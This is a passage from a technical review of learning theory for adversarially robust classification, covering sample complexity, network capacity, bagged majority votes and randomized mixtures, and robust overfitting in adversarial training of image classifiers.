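Schmidt and colleagues give a second model, in which the outcome depends on the type of classifier. Every coordinate is now +1 or −1, like a pixel that is either black or white. The centre θ is a string of such values, and each coordinate of an example matches that of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one training example is again enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%.

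Linear classifiers still need more data to be robust. With τ at that level, any method that returns a linear classifier needs on the order of r²d/log d examples before its expected robust error drops clearly below one half. The range of r that matters is smaller than in the Gaussian model, because once r exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data the learner has. At the values of r where a linear classifier can succeed, the requirement is about √d, as in the Gaussian model, up to the logarithm.

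A learner who first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 doesn't need the extra data. An evader with r below 1 can turn a +1 into 0.1 but can't change its sign, so rounding restores the original input. The robust error then equals the ordinary error, and one example is enough for both.

The two models are equally easy for ordinary learning, but robust learning needs about √d times as many examples in one as in the other. The number of examples needed for accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for robustness. The need for extra examples can also come from the class H as much as from the data, and a learner who knows the right nonlinear step can avoid it.

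### What the image experiments found in 2018

To test whether real images behave like either model, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They trained the networks against projected gradient descent attacks, and for each sample size and attack strength they kept the best result over several network sizes and training settings.

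On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more images than reaching the same accuracy without one. SVHN is the most informative case because it is large enough for the curves to flatten, and ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the network had the same gap of about 50 points that Yin and colleagues report, but it still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so the failure to generalize was mostly in robustness.

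Rounding also helped on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. Networks with a fixed thresholding layer at the front needed far fewer training images, and against changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, this layer alone brought them close to the best robustness then known. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take all intermediate values, the layer made no significant difference. Both results support the theory, which had predicted them.

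The sample-size curves are weaker evidence that robustness needs much more data than accuracy. They show how many images adversarial training needed, and a more efficient method might need fewer. The Gaussian theorem covers every method, but it applies to a simple model of data, not to photographs. The experiments also predate most work on using unlabelled and generated images in place of additional labelled ones.

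### More data can widen a different gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can move robust models further from standard ones, though it should bring them closer if robustness is short of data. The gap in the title is how much higher the robust learner's loss is than the standard learner's when both train on the same sample and are tested on fresh data without any attack. This is different from the robust generalization gap.

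Their main result again concerns Gaussian clouds. The loss is −y(w·x), which keeps falling as the score rises, and no weight may exceed a cap W in absolute value. The ordinary learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and sets each weight to +W or −W according to the sign of that coordinate's average. The robust learner does the same but sets the weight to zero if the average is smaller than r in absolute value, because the evader could cancel such a coordinate.

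Suppose that every coordinate of the class centre equals μ. If r is larger than μ, more data makes the robust learner surer that it should drop every coordinate, while the ordinary learner becomes surer of every sign. The distance between them grows with each additional example and never shrinks. If r is smaller than μ, the distance grows at first, because ordinary learning profits sooner from the data, and later shrinks to zero. The growth lasts at least as long as n is below

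max{ 3/2, 2 ln(1/(1 − r/μ)) } · (σ/μ)².

With μ = 1, σ = 6 and r = 0.5, as in the table above, this is 54 examples, and with r = 0.9 it is about 166. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for coordinates that take two values. In their simulations of one-dimensional regression with normally distributed inputs, the distance kept growing even for a very weak evader.

The result is correct but easy to over-interpret. In the example with r = 0.5, the formula for robust error shows that the robust learner's error under attack falls from nearly 100% with four examples to about 7% with 16, even as the distance grows. At 16 examples, both learners classify practically every unaltered input correctly. The whole distance comes from larger scores on inputs that both get right, which lower this loss but do not change the error rate. In the case where the distance never shrinks, r exceeds every coordinate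 of the centre. No robust linear classifier exists in that case, because the attack pushes the average score of any linear classifier below zero and makes it err more than half the time.

An engineer who tracks only the loss on unaltered data could conclude that extra examples are harming the robust model when they are making it more robust.

### Networks that are too small

So far, the learner has failed because it lacked information about the data. A learner can also fail because no classifier in its class is robust enough. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that practical neural networks fail for this second reason.

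Li and colleagues assume that the two classes are well separated and that the adversary can move an input only a small fraction of the distance between them. A robust classifier then exists, because one can assign each input to the class whose region is nearer. Yang and colleagues observed in 2020 that standard image datasets have this property, and concluded that the training algorithms must be responsible for the lack of robustness. Li and colleagues reply that a network of reasonable size may be unable to represent the robust classifier.

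They show that a network needs at most roughly N × d weights to classify N training examples robustly, ignoring logarithms, where d is the input dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million weights, which is large but feasible. To classify fresh examples robustly, the network may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with d. If the data lie on a k-dimensional curved surface, the upper and lower bounds are both exponential in k instead of d.

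The lower bound holds even for some classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly, although a linear classifier has only about d weights. This must be because the flat boundary runs too close to the data. Points from opposite classes can be far apart and yet all lie near the boundary, where a small perturbation moves them across it. A robust boundary has to bend around each group of points, and it may need exponentially many bends.

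A learner whose network is too small therefore does well in the empirical game and badly in the population game. More data can't fix its poor performance in the population game, because even the best classifier in H has a high robust test error. The robust generalization gap is large, although the excess robust error may be zero. A much larger sample could still close the gap, but it would do so by raising the robust training error, because the network could no longer fit the attacked training examples.

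How much this explains in practice depends on k and the constants in the exponent, which the theorem does not fix for real images. The result is also worst-case. For every network size below the exponential one, there are some well-separated classes that a network of that size cannot classify robustly, but real image classes need not be among them. Li and colleagues only conjecture that limited capacity, not the training algorithm, causes the observed loss of robust accuracy. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) reaches a related conclusion. If fitting the training set robustly takes a much larger network than merely fitting it, robust accuracy on fresh data has a ceiling, which may be low.

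### The law of robustness

Another argument about size starts from smoothness. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance its input moves, so a small L limits what an evader can do. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(nd/p),

for a broad family of data distributions. Fitting the labels in any way at all takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. They called this the law of robustness. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values and a network with ten million parameters, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 4, up to constants and logarithms.

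The law concerns how a model fits its training data. As Li and colleagues object, it doesn't bound the robust test error. Bubeck and Sellke themselves described the connection with robust generalization as an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* sets out to supply it for the squared loss. Let v be the variance of the noise in the labels, t the model's ordinary training loss, and r the distance that the evader can move an input. Then

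robust generalization gap ≥ v − (√t + Lr)²

whenever √t + Lr is below √v. A smooth model that fits a noisy label at a training point also nearly fits it in the neighbourhood, so its robust training loss is low. On fresh data, no model can have a loss below v, because nobody can predict noise. With v = 0.25, a perfect fit and Lr = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.01 and the robust test loss is at least 0.25.

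This does link the two subjects, but it doesn't show that the evader causes the gap. The lower bound is largest when r is zero, where it describes ordinary overfitting to noisy labels, and it falls as the evader gets stronger. It is also weak on datasets whose labels are nearly all correct.

The same work uses Rademacher complexity to derive how L must grow with the sample size when the model fits the labels better than the noise allows. Over the whole class of smooth functions, it recovers the rate n^(1/d), which Wu and colleagues had already proved for arbitrary distributions on a bounded region. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this rate implies almost no growth in L. When the analysis is confined to functions with a small robust loss, the bound on L also depends on r. Neither version directly involves the number of parameters, which was central to the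 original law. The theorems of Li and colleagues are more relevant to whether a training equilibrium generalizes.

### The objection that the distributions are chosen

Nearly all the results above assume distributions that theorists chose because they could analyse them. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most formal results use simple synthetic models, such as mixtures of Gaussians, whose assumptions are unrealistic for real datasets.

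Schmidt and colleagues answer that simplicity is an advantage in a lower bound, because if even two Gaussian clouds require √d times more data, so does any richer problem that contains them as a special case. This holds for a learner who must cope with every θ but, as they acknowledge, doesn't settle how hard one particular problem is. Real images might have a much smaller σ, or the learner might know something about θ in advance.

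Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the data needed for robustness. In the worked example, every coordinate of θ was 1. If the learner had known only that all the coordinates were equal, a single example would have been enough. Its 10,000 coordinates, each multiplied by the label, add up to about 10,000, give or take 600, so the learner could be sure of the common sign and use θ itself. The averaging learner needed 16 examples because it treated each coordinate as a separate unknown. Convolutional networks also build in this kind of knowledge, though far less of it, by applying the same small filter across the whole image.

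The amount of data needed also depends on the adversary that theorists assume. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that robust learning can need arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning, but it constructs a class in which robustness to all but a small share of alterations needs only as many examples as ordinary accuracy. This weaker guarantee is useful for a camera with random noise but not much help for a spam filter, because a spammer will search for the alterations it doesn't cover.

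A more general reply to the objection is to study a large family of distributions at once. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, do this for data in which the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. They measure how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the best possible ordinary error, and find the rate that the best learner achieves on the worst distribution in the family. If the smoothness is the same in every direction, the rate is

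n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + a term that depends on r but not on n,

where β measures the smoothness and α measures how rarely the label is close to a toss-up. The first term is exactly the rate for ordinary classification. The second is the price of facing an evader at all, and no amount of data removes it. In this family, then, robustness doesn't need more data than accuracy, as far as the dependence on n goes.

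That result is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' because the two hold different things fixed. Zhang and colleagues fix the dimension and let the sample grow, and their rate omits constant factors, which would include a factor of √d. Schmidt and colleagues study how the data requirement grows with the dimension. The rate is also too slow for the comparison to matter in practice for images. With β = α = 1 and only ten dimensions, halving the first term takes 64 times as much data, with or without an evader, and with 3,072 dimensions it is infeasible. Every distribution in the family must also have at least some minimum density at every point of the input space, which for images would include patterns of pure static. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, and ordinary networks learn to classify them from far fewer examples than this rate would require.

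## The case that a mixture of classifiers generalizes where a single one fails

A learner that must choose a single classifier from its class can fail even when it has plenty of data and the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Montasser and colleagues proved this in 2019 for a class whose VC dimension is only 1. They also proved that a majority vote among members of the class avoids this failure, but their bound on the number of examples was enormous. Two preprints, by Montasser in August 2026 and by Hanneke and Shaeiri in September, reduce the bound to the number of examples needed for ordinary learning.

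### A class that defeats every proper learner

Suppose that every input in use has the correct label +1 and that no two perturbation sets overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 on all of these inputs and on all but a few isolated perturbed versions of them, which are its weak spots. No two classifiers share a weak spot, so the VC dimension is 1. To label two points in all four ways, the class would need one classifier that outputs −1 at both points and another that outputs −1 at just one of them, and those two classifiers would share a weak spot.

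Suppose there are 300 such inputs. The class consists of one classifier for each choice of 100 inputs, with weak spots near exactly those 100. The target is a classifier chosen at random from this class, and the data distribution is uniform over the 200 inputs where the target has no weak spot, so the target has zero robust error.

A learner with 100 training examples sees about 79 different inputs. It can easily find a classifier with no weak spot near any of them, which brings the robust training error to zero. The distribution can produce 121 of the other 221 inputs, but nothing in the sample distinguishes these from the 100 it can't produce. The classifier's 100 weak spots are all near the 221 unseen inputs, and on average about 55 of them are near inputs that the distribution can produce. Its robust test error is therefore about 27%, although it makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

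RERM fails here, as does any other way of choosing a classifier from the class, because every classifier in it has 100 weak spots. Montasser and colleagues prove that with 3n inputs and n examples, every proper learner has some distribution on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A larger sample would solve the problem for any fixed number of inputs, so they combine infinitely many of these classes, one for each sample size, into a single class that still has VC dimension 1. However many examples the learner gets, one part of the combined class has too many inputs for that sample size. Classifiers from the other parts don't help there, because they output −1 on that part's unaltered inputs.

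A majority vote among any three classifiers from the 300-input class, however, has no robust error. At most one of the three misclassifies any input the evader submits, so the other two outvote it. The vote outputs +1 on every input, which no classifier in the class does, so only an improper learner can return it.

Theorists construct isolated weak spots like these for proofs, and single classifiers do well in some ordinary classes. For linear classifiers, the result of Cullina and colleagues guarantees that RERM succeeds with a number of examples proportional to the dimension. Researchers have also tried to make a single classifier sufficient by asking it only to match the lowest robust error in the class against a slightly stronger evader. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri's review of that work, every proper learner still fails on some classes of VC dimension 1, although a variant of RERM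 succeeds under extra geometric conditions.

### The first voting learner

The improper learner that Montasser and colleagues proposed in 2019 works for every class of finite VC dimension d and every evader. When the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run RERM on every small group of training examples, with a group size proportional to d, and keep all the resulting classifiers.
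2. List every alteration of every training example, then keep only one alteration for each distinct pattern of right and wrong answers that these classifiers give. The list is finite even if the perturbation sets are not.
3. Apply boosting, which repeatedly puts more weight on the alterations that the classifiers chosen so far get wrong, and adds a classifier that does well under the new weights. Stop when at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right on every alteration in the list.
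4. Thin out the vote to a smaller number of classifiers that still has a correct majority everywhere.

The final vote correctly classifies every alteration of every training example, yet it depends only on a small part of the sample. This limits how much it can overfit the remaining examples, and the proof uses that limit to bound the error on fresh data.

How far the vote can shrink depends on the dual VC dimension, d\*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every combination of +1 and −1 outputs occurs on some input. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10.

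The 2019 learner needs about d·d\*/ε examples to reach a robust error of ε, ignoring logarithms. When d = 10, that can be 20,470/ε examples, compared with roughly 10/ε for ordinary learning. Computation is an even bigger problem, and Montasser puts the number of RERM calls on the order of nᵈ, which is 10⁴⁰ when d = 10 and n = 10,000 examples.

### Bagging needs no more data than ordinary learning

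Both 2026 papers replace boosting with bagging, a much simpler method that Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same learner on many random parts of the sample and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

In Montasser's version, the learner picks a random length t between a quarter of the sample and nearly all of it, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them. It repeats this many times and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2, runs RERM on the ones it keeps, and averages the resulting classifiers over all 2ⁿ possible subsets.

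If some classifier in H is perfectly robust, both papers prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust test error of the vote ≤ C · ( d + ln(1/δ) ) / n,

where C is a constant that depends on neither the class nor the evader. The learner therefore needs about d/ε examples for a robust error of ε. If no classifier in H is perfectly robust, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that about d/ε² examples bring the learner within ε of the best one. Up to constants, these are the requirements for ordinary learning. No method can improve on them for all evaders at once, since an evader who changes nothing is among those that the theorem covers.

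Against a particular evader, a learner may need far fewer training examples. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case of an evader who can turn any input into any other. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer can then be robust, and if one of the two such classifiers is perfectly robust, a single example is enough to identify it.

The theorems also remove the ln(k) that appears in uniform convergence bounds when an evader can alter each input in k ways. This improvement comes from the vote and not just from a better proof, because Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of ln(k).

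These are recent preprints, but the two proofs reach the same rate for the perfectly robust case by different arguments, and Hanneke and Shaeiri say they obtained their results independently. Their proof for that case is short enough to check by hand. Both proofs rely on the fact that a single alteration must fool most of the classifiers to fool the vote.

### One alteration has to fool most of the classifiers

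Write f_S for the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S. The expected robust error of a single classifier is

E over S and (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of 1{ f_S(z) ≠ y } ],

where the term in braces counts as 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. The evader sees the classifier and picks a new alteration for each one. An evader who faces a vote among many such classifiers has to choose one alteration for all of them, and the share it can fool is on average

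E over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of Pr over S { f_S(z) ≠ y } ].

The maximum is now taken after averaging over samples. In the 300-input class, if the learner breaks ties at random, the average of the maxima is 27%, but the maximum of the averages is practically zero because each weak spot belongs to only one of a vast number of classifiers.

Montasser proves that the quantity for the vote is always small when n is large compared with d. If the evader commits in advance to a rule that gives one alteration φ(x) for every input x, then classifying φ(x) correctly is an ordinary learning problem. Its VC dimension is at most d because the rule is the same for every classifier. RERM correctly classifies every alteration of its training examples, including φ(x) for each example x. Standard learning theory then bounds its error on φ(x) for fresh x by about d/n.

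The evader's best rule against the whole population of classifiers depends on the data distribution and on RERM, but not on which sample the learner drew. It therefore counts as a rule chosen in advance, so the bound applies to it. This avoids the problem that made uniform convergence over pairs of strategies fail, which was that an evasion rule could single out the training examples.

The learner has only one sample, however, and can't draw new ones from the distribution. Bagging imitates new samples by resampling the original. When the resamples are nearly as large as the original, a given example is missing from at least 37% of them, so it is new to the classifiers trained on those resamples.

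### Counting the mistakes of a vote

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof turns this idea into a counting argument that uses no probability. It starts with a sample of n examples on which some classifier in H has no robust error. For each subset A of the sample, let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns for A. Each example i has its own majority vote, taken over all h_A whose subset A omits i. Let q be the number of examples for which the evader can fool this vote by altering the example, and for each of them let zᵢ be one successful alteration. The aim is to show that q is at most 60d, however large n is.

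Half of the 2ⁿ subsets omit example i. If the vote of the classifiers trained on those subsets is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of those classifiers are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ. The number of chosen alterations at which h_A is wrong, averaged over all subsets A, is therefore at least q/4. Since no classifier can be wrong at more than q of them, at least 1/16 of the subsets must give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more. If the share were smaller, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.

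The chosen alterations are just q points, and a class of VC dimension d can label them in at most (eq/d)ᵈ ways once q is at least d, where e is the base of natural logarithms. At least 2ⁿ/16 subsets have q/5 or more errors, so some single pattern of errors must come from at least

2ⁿ / ( 16 · (eq/d)ᵈ )

of them.

But RERM never errs on an alteration of an example in its own training subset. If h_A is wrong at zᵢ, then A omits example i. All the subsets that produce the common pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

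2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)ᵈ.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q can't be very large. With d = 1 and q = 60, for example, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, which contradicts the inequality. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the inequality always fails once q exceeds 60d.

The omitted example serves as a new test example for a vote trained on the other n − 1 examples, so the vote's expected robust test error is at most 60d/n. Combining the votes trained on many initial segments of the sample gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, not just on average.

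The perturbation sets can be infinite because the count uses only one altered input per example. The argument fails for single classifiers because each omitted example then has its own classifier, which errs at its own altered input, and no classifier has to be wrong on many of the chosen altered inputs.

The constant is as large as 60 because the bound covers every class, distribution and evader. For the malware detector with a single threshold, d is 1, so the bound requires 6,000 examples to bring the expected robust error down to 1%. A learner that always chose the highest permitted threshold needed only 149 malware examples to reach the same error with 95% confidence.

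A bagged vote can also reduce to a single classifier. A majority vote among thresholds flags a file when at least half of them do, and their median flags the same files. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner succeeds whenever the class H has a finite projection number. This is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of classifiers in H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them disagree with it. About k·d·ln(k)/ε examples then suffice. Thresholds have k = 2, but no finite k works for the class that defeats proper learners. Many of its members can be combined in a vote that outputs +1 at every altered input with at most one member disagreeing at each, but no single member outputs +1 at all of those inputs.

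### When no classifier is perfectly robust

Classes used in practice rarely contain a perfectly robust classifier. In this case, Montasser first finds the largest part of the sample that some classifier in the class classifies robustly and correctly, then boosts bagged votes on that part. The final classifier takes a vote among these votes, and the bound on its excess robust error is on the order of √( d·ln²(n)/n ).

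Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithm with a different learner. It uses the first two thirds of the sample to compute, for any input, the share of bagged classifiers that answer +1. It then uses the last third to choose the share needed to answer +1, picking the cut-off with the lowest robust error instead of fixing it at one half. Choosing the cut-off takes little data because it is again a problem with a single threshold. A cut-off's robust error depends only on the highest share the evader can reach from each negative example and the lowest it can reach from each positive one.

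The proof again compares examples that a subset keeps with examples that it omits. On the examples the subset keeps, RERM makes no more errors than the best classifier for the full sample. A coin toss decides whether the subset omits each example, so errors can concentrate on the omitted examples only as far as the class can fit random signs. Rademacher complexity measures this ability, and VC dimension limits it. The alterations are again the same for every classifier, so this is the ordinary Rademacher complexity, without an evader.

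If R\* is the lowest robust test error in H, the resulting guarantee is

robust test error ≤ R\* + C · ( √( R\* · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the best classifier improves. If d = 100, R\* = 1% and there are 100,000 examples, the excess robust error is at most about 0.4 percentage points, setting C to 1 and ignoring the confidence term for simplicity. Under the same simplifications, Montasser's bound gives about 36 points, which shows how much the logarithm can matter.

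### How many classifiers have to vote

Training 2ⁿ classifiers is infeasible, so the learner trains a random selection of them. The selection has to reflect the full vote at every input simultaneously, because the evader will look for an input where it doesn't. Each input can be treated as a function that labels the classifiers, and the capacity of this family of functions is the dual VC dimension, d\*. Both papers show that about d\* classifiers, plus a term for the confidence level, are enough for each vote. The learner can train them in parallel, while boosting has to add its classifiers one after another.

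With bagging, the number of examples thus no longer depends on d\*, but the number of RERM calls still does. Montasser proves that this dependence is unavoidable in general. For every d, there are classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d\* calls has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has.

For example, suppose d is 10 and the learner has received 2,046 different classifiers, one fewer than d\*. The class allows two altered inputs, one with correct label +1 and the other −1, that these classifiers can't tell apart. Half of them label both inputs +1, and the other half label both −1. All the remaining classifiers, which almost certainly include the perfectly robust one, label both inputs correctly. The learner has almost no information about which input has which label, so it is wrong about half the time however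 it combines its classifiers. In ordinary learning, as Montasser notes, a vote among three classifiers is enough.

This lower bound applies to specially built classes and a learner that can access the class only through RERM. For linear classifiers, d\* is about the same as d, and for feed-forward networks with threshold units it is at most polynomial in d. A polynomial bound is far better than an exponential one, but for a large network it could still require training an impractical number of copies.

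### How this fits with the Gaussian clouds

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning needs more data than standard learning when the data come from Gaussian clouds, and this result applies to majority votes too. Hanneke and Shaeiri nevertheless conclude that robust learning needs no more data than standard learning when the guarantee has to hold for every distribution.

Both statements are true because one concerns every possible distribution and the other concerns only the clouds. For linear classifiers with 10,000 coordinates, guaranteeing 1% ordinary error on every possible distribution takes on the order of a million examples, and the same number, up to a constant factor, is enough for robustness. On the clouds, the averaging learner needed one example for accuracy and 16 for robustness, but both numbers are tiny compared with a million.

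Bagging doesn't reduce the extra robust error on the clouds. There, a learner that averages the training examples after multiplying each by its label solves the empirical game exactly. If bagging trains this learner on every subset of the sample, each subset can be paired with its complement. On any altered input, at least one classifier in each pair gives a score with the same sign as the full-sample classifier's score, because that score is the average of the pair's scores, weighted by subset size. At least half of the classifiers therefore agree with the full-sample classifier, so the vote gives the same label except in ties. With nine examples, the robust error stays at about 22%.

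Voting helped in the 300-input class because different alterations fooled different classifiers. On the clouds, with so few examples, the evader can find one alteration that fools most of them, so voting helps little. An engineer whose data resemble the clouds would still get an accurate classifier long before a robust one, and the 2026 theorems give no reason to expect otherwise.

### Drawing a classifier at random

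Game theorists usually use "mixture" differently, to mean that the learner draws one classifier at random for each input. The evader knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Meunier and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three points on a line. Half of the data are negative and lie at 0, and the other half are positive and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The evader can move any point by at most 1. One classifier labels a point positive only if it is below −1/2, and the other only if it is above 1/2.

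Without an evader, each classifier misses one of the two positive groups and has an error of 1/4. With an evader, each has a robust error of 1, because the evader moves positive points to 0, where both classifiers output −1, and negative points to whichever side the classifier labels +1.

If the learner picks one of the two classifiers by a fair coin toss, the evader can still fool both by moving the positive points to 0. But the evader can move a negative point to only one side, where it fools only one classifier, so that attack works half the time and the robust error falls to 3/4.

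The learner's coin toss is not part of a Nash equilibrium if the evader always moves negative points to the same side, because the learner could lower its error to 1/2 by always using the classifier that answers −1 there. If the evader also tosses a coin to choose the side, the error is 3/4 for any mixture of the two classifiers, so the two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium. Economists call it mixed because the players randomize.

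Meunier and colleagues prove that the same balance exists in general. For any data distribution, and any bounded loss with mild continuity conditions, the lowest error that a randomizing learner can guarantee equals the highest error that a randomizing evader can guarantee:

min over mixtures of max over attacks = max over attacks of min over mixtures.

The learner may only be able to come arbitrarily close to this value, so the theorem gives approximate equilibria. An evader who commits to the right random attack without seeing the mixture does as much damage as one who sees it first. The theorem applies to both the true distribution and the one that puts equal weight on each training example, so an approximate equilibrium exists in both the population game and the empirical game. Linking the two games requires a separate generalization result, such as the one by Attias and colleagues.

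Random draws and majority votes also protect the learner in different ways. When a vote is wrong at some alteration, at least half of its classifiers are wrong there, so the vote's robust error is at most twice that of a random draw from the same classifiers. The vote's error can also be much lower. With three classifiers from the 300-input class, the vote has no robust error, but an evader who faces a random draw succeeds a third of the time on any input near a weak spot. The draw also has to stay secret. If the evader learns which classifier is in use before attacking, the learner's error is the average of the single classifiers' robust errors, which is 1 in the three-point example.

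The three-point example also shows that the choice of classifiers matters more than the mixing. A classifier that always answers −1 would have a robust error of 1/2, below the 3/4 of the best mixture. A rule that answers +1 only when both classifiers do would also always answer −1, since they never answer +1 together.

In 2021, Meunier and colleagues tested random mixtures of up to four ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks jointly, attacking the current mixture at each step and adjusting the probability of choosing each network as training went on. Under an attack adapted to mixtures, the mixtures' accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than that of a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and about twelve times as long with four.

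This evidence is weak because the researchers kept the better of two runs for each set-up and used the test images to choose which version of each model to keep. They acknowledge that the experiments required too many resources for them to draw precise conclusions. The experiments also don't test bagging, since every network could learn from the whole training set.

### From the theorems to neural networks

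The counting proof needs every classifier to be right on every alteration of its own training examples, but adversarial training only approximates RERM. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's argument for the imperfect case, if each classifier's robust training error is at most η above the lowest possible on its subset, the bound on the average loss over omitted examples rises by at most η. A training method whose robust training error is within a few percentage points of RERM's would therefore weaken the guarantee by only a few percentage points.

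The VC dimension, d, is a bigger problem. The bagging theorems remove the extra term that the evader adds to the bound, but for a large network the ordinary d/n term is enough to make the bound uninformative. The theorems therefore can't rule out that networks trained on different parts of the data share most of their weak spots, in which case one alteration would defeat the vote. Attacks transfer easily between networks, which suggests that such sharing is common.

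Bagging would also leave each network with less data. Binomial bagging uses half of the examples on average, and Montasser's resampling includes only about 40% of the distinct ones. If robust accuracy is still rising steeply with the number of images, each network in the vote would be noticeably weaker than one trained on all the images, and voting would have to make up that loss before it could improve on a single network.

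The guarantee also compares the vote only with the best single classifier in H. Li and colleagues suspect that practical networks are too small to be robust. If the networks in H are too small, a vote can match the best of them and still have a high robust test error.

Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve robust generalization. They also ask whether it could reduce robust overfitting, the rise in robust test error late in adversarial training.

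## The case that the training procedure causes the gap

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that networks in adversarial training routinely become robust and then lose some of that robustness as they continue to train on the same data. They called this robust overfitting. Too little data or too small a network would limit robustness throughout training, but neither explains by itself why robustness would rise and then fall.

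### Networks that lose robustness as they train

In their main experiment, they trained a wide residual network, a common design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. The evader could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, and during training they computed its changes with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

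The robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% just after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling. The error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so measuring only that error would have made the extra training look harmless.

The same thing happened on three other datasets, and also when the limit applied to the total change in an image (its Euclidean length) instead of to each pixel value:

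| Dataset | Limit on each pixel value: lowest robust test error | At the end | Limit on total change: lowest robust test error | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The ImageNet figures are the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training published networks instead of starting from scratch, and the error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. The error on unaltered images also rose by 13 and 23 points, so the networks were getting worse overall.

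On CIFAR-10, the network with 43.2% robust test error belongs to the same class H as the final network. The final network therefore has an excess robust error of at least about 8 points, which a lack of capacity can't explain. When Rice and colleagues varied the network's width, wider networks reached a lower minimum error during training, but at every width the network was much less robust at the end than at its best.

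The final network is also the better solution of the empirical game, since its robust training error is lower. This distinguishes robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when training uses a one-step attack. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist only that attack, so a stronger attack on the training images reveals the failure. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training, and no test on the training images can detect it.

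### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to save the network at regular intervals and keep the version that does best under attack on held-out images. Rice and colleagues tried this with a smaller network, a ResNet18, using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images. The version they picked had a robust test error of 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% of the version that did best on the test set.

Early stopping also made plain adversarial training perform about as well as TRADES, a 2019 method whose result on CIFAR-10 researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. TRADES penalizes a network for giving different outputs on altered and unaltered images, and its reported error under attack was 43.4%. With the same architecture and test attack, Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% by stopping plain adversarial training early. When they let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

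They then tried standard remedies for overfitting on the ResNet18. Penalizing the absolute values or squares of the weights left the robust test error at 53.0% and 55.2%, respectively, at the end of training. Masking a random patch of each image (cutout) gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images and their labels (mixup) gave 49.1%. The lowest errors that these four methods reached during training were between 46.3% and 48.6%, compared with 46.7% without them. The methods could limit the rise in error late in training, but they barely improved on the best network trained without them. Only adding unlabelled images produced a clearly better network, whose lowest error was 40.2%.

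Early stopping narrows the robust generalization gap by lowering the robust test error and by keeping the robust training error from falling as far as it otherwise would. Only the lower test error makes the network safer. Other remedies can therefore be judged by whether their robust test error is lower than that of plain adversarial training stopped early. A remedy that only makes the training images harder to fit would shrink the gap without meeting this standard.

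### The cut in the learning rate

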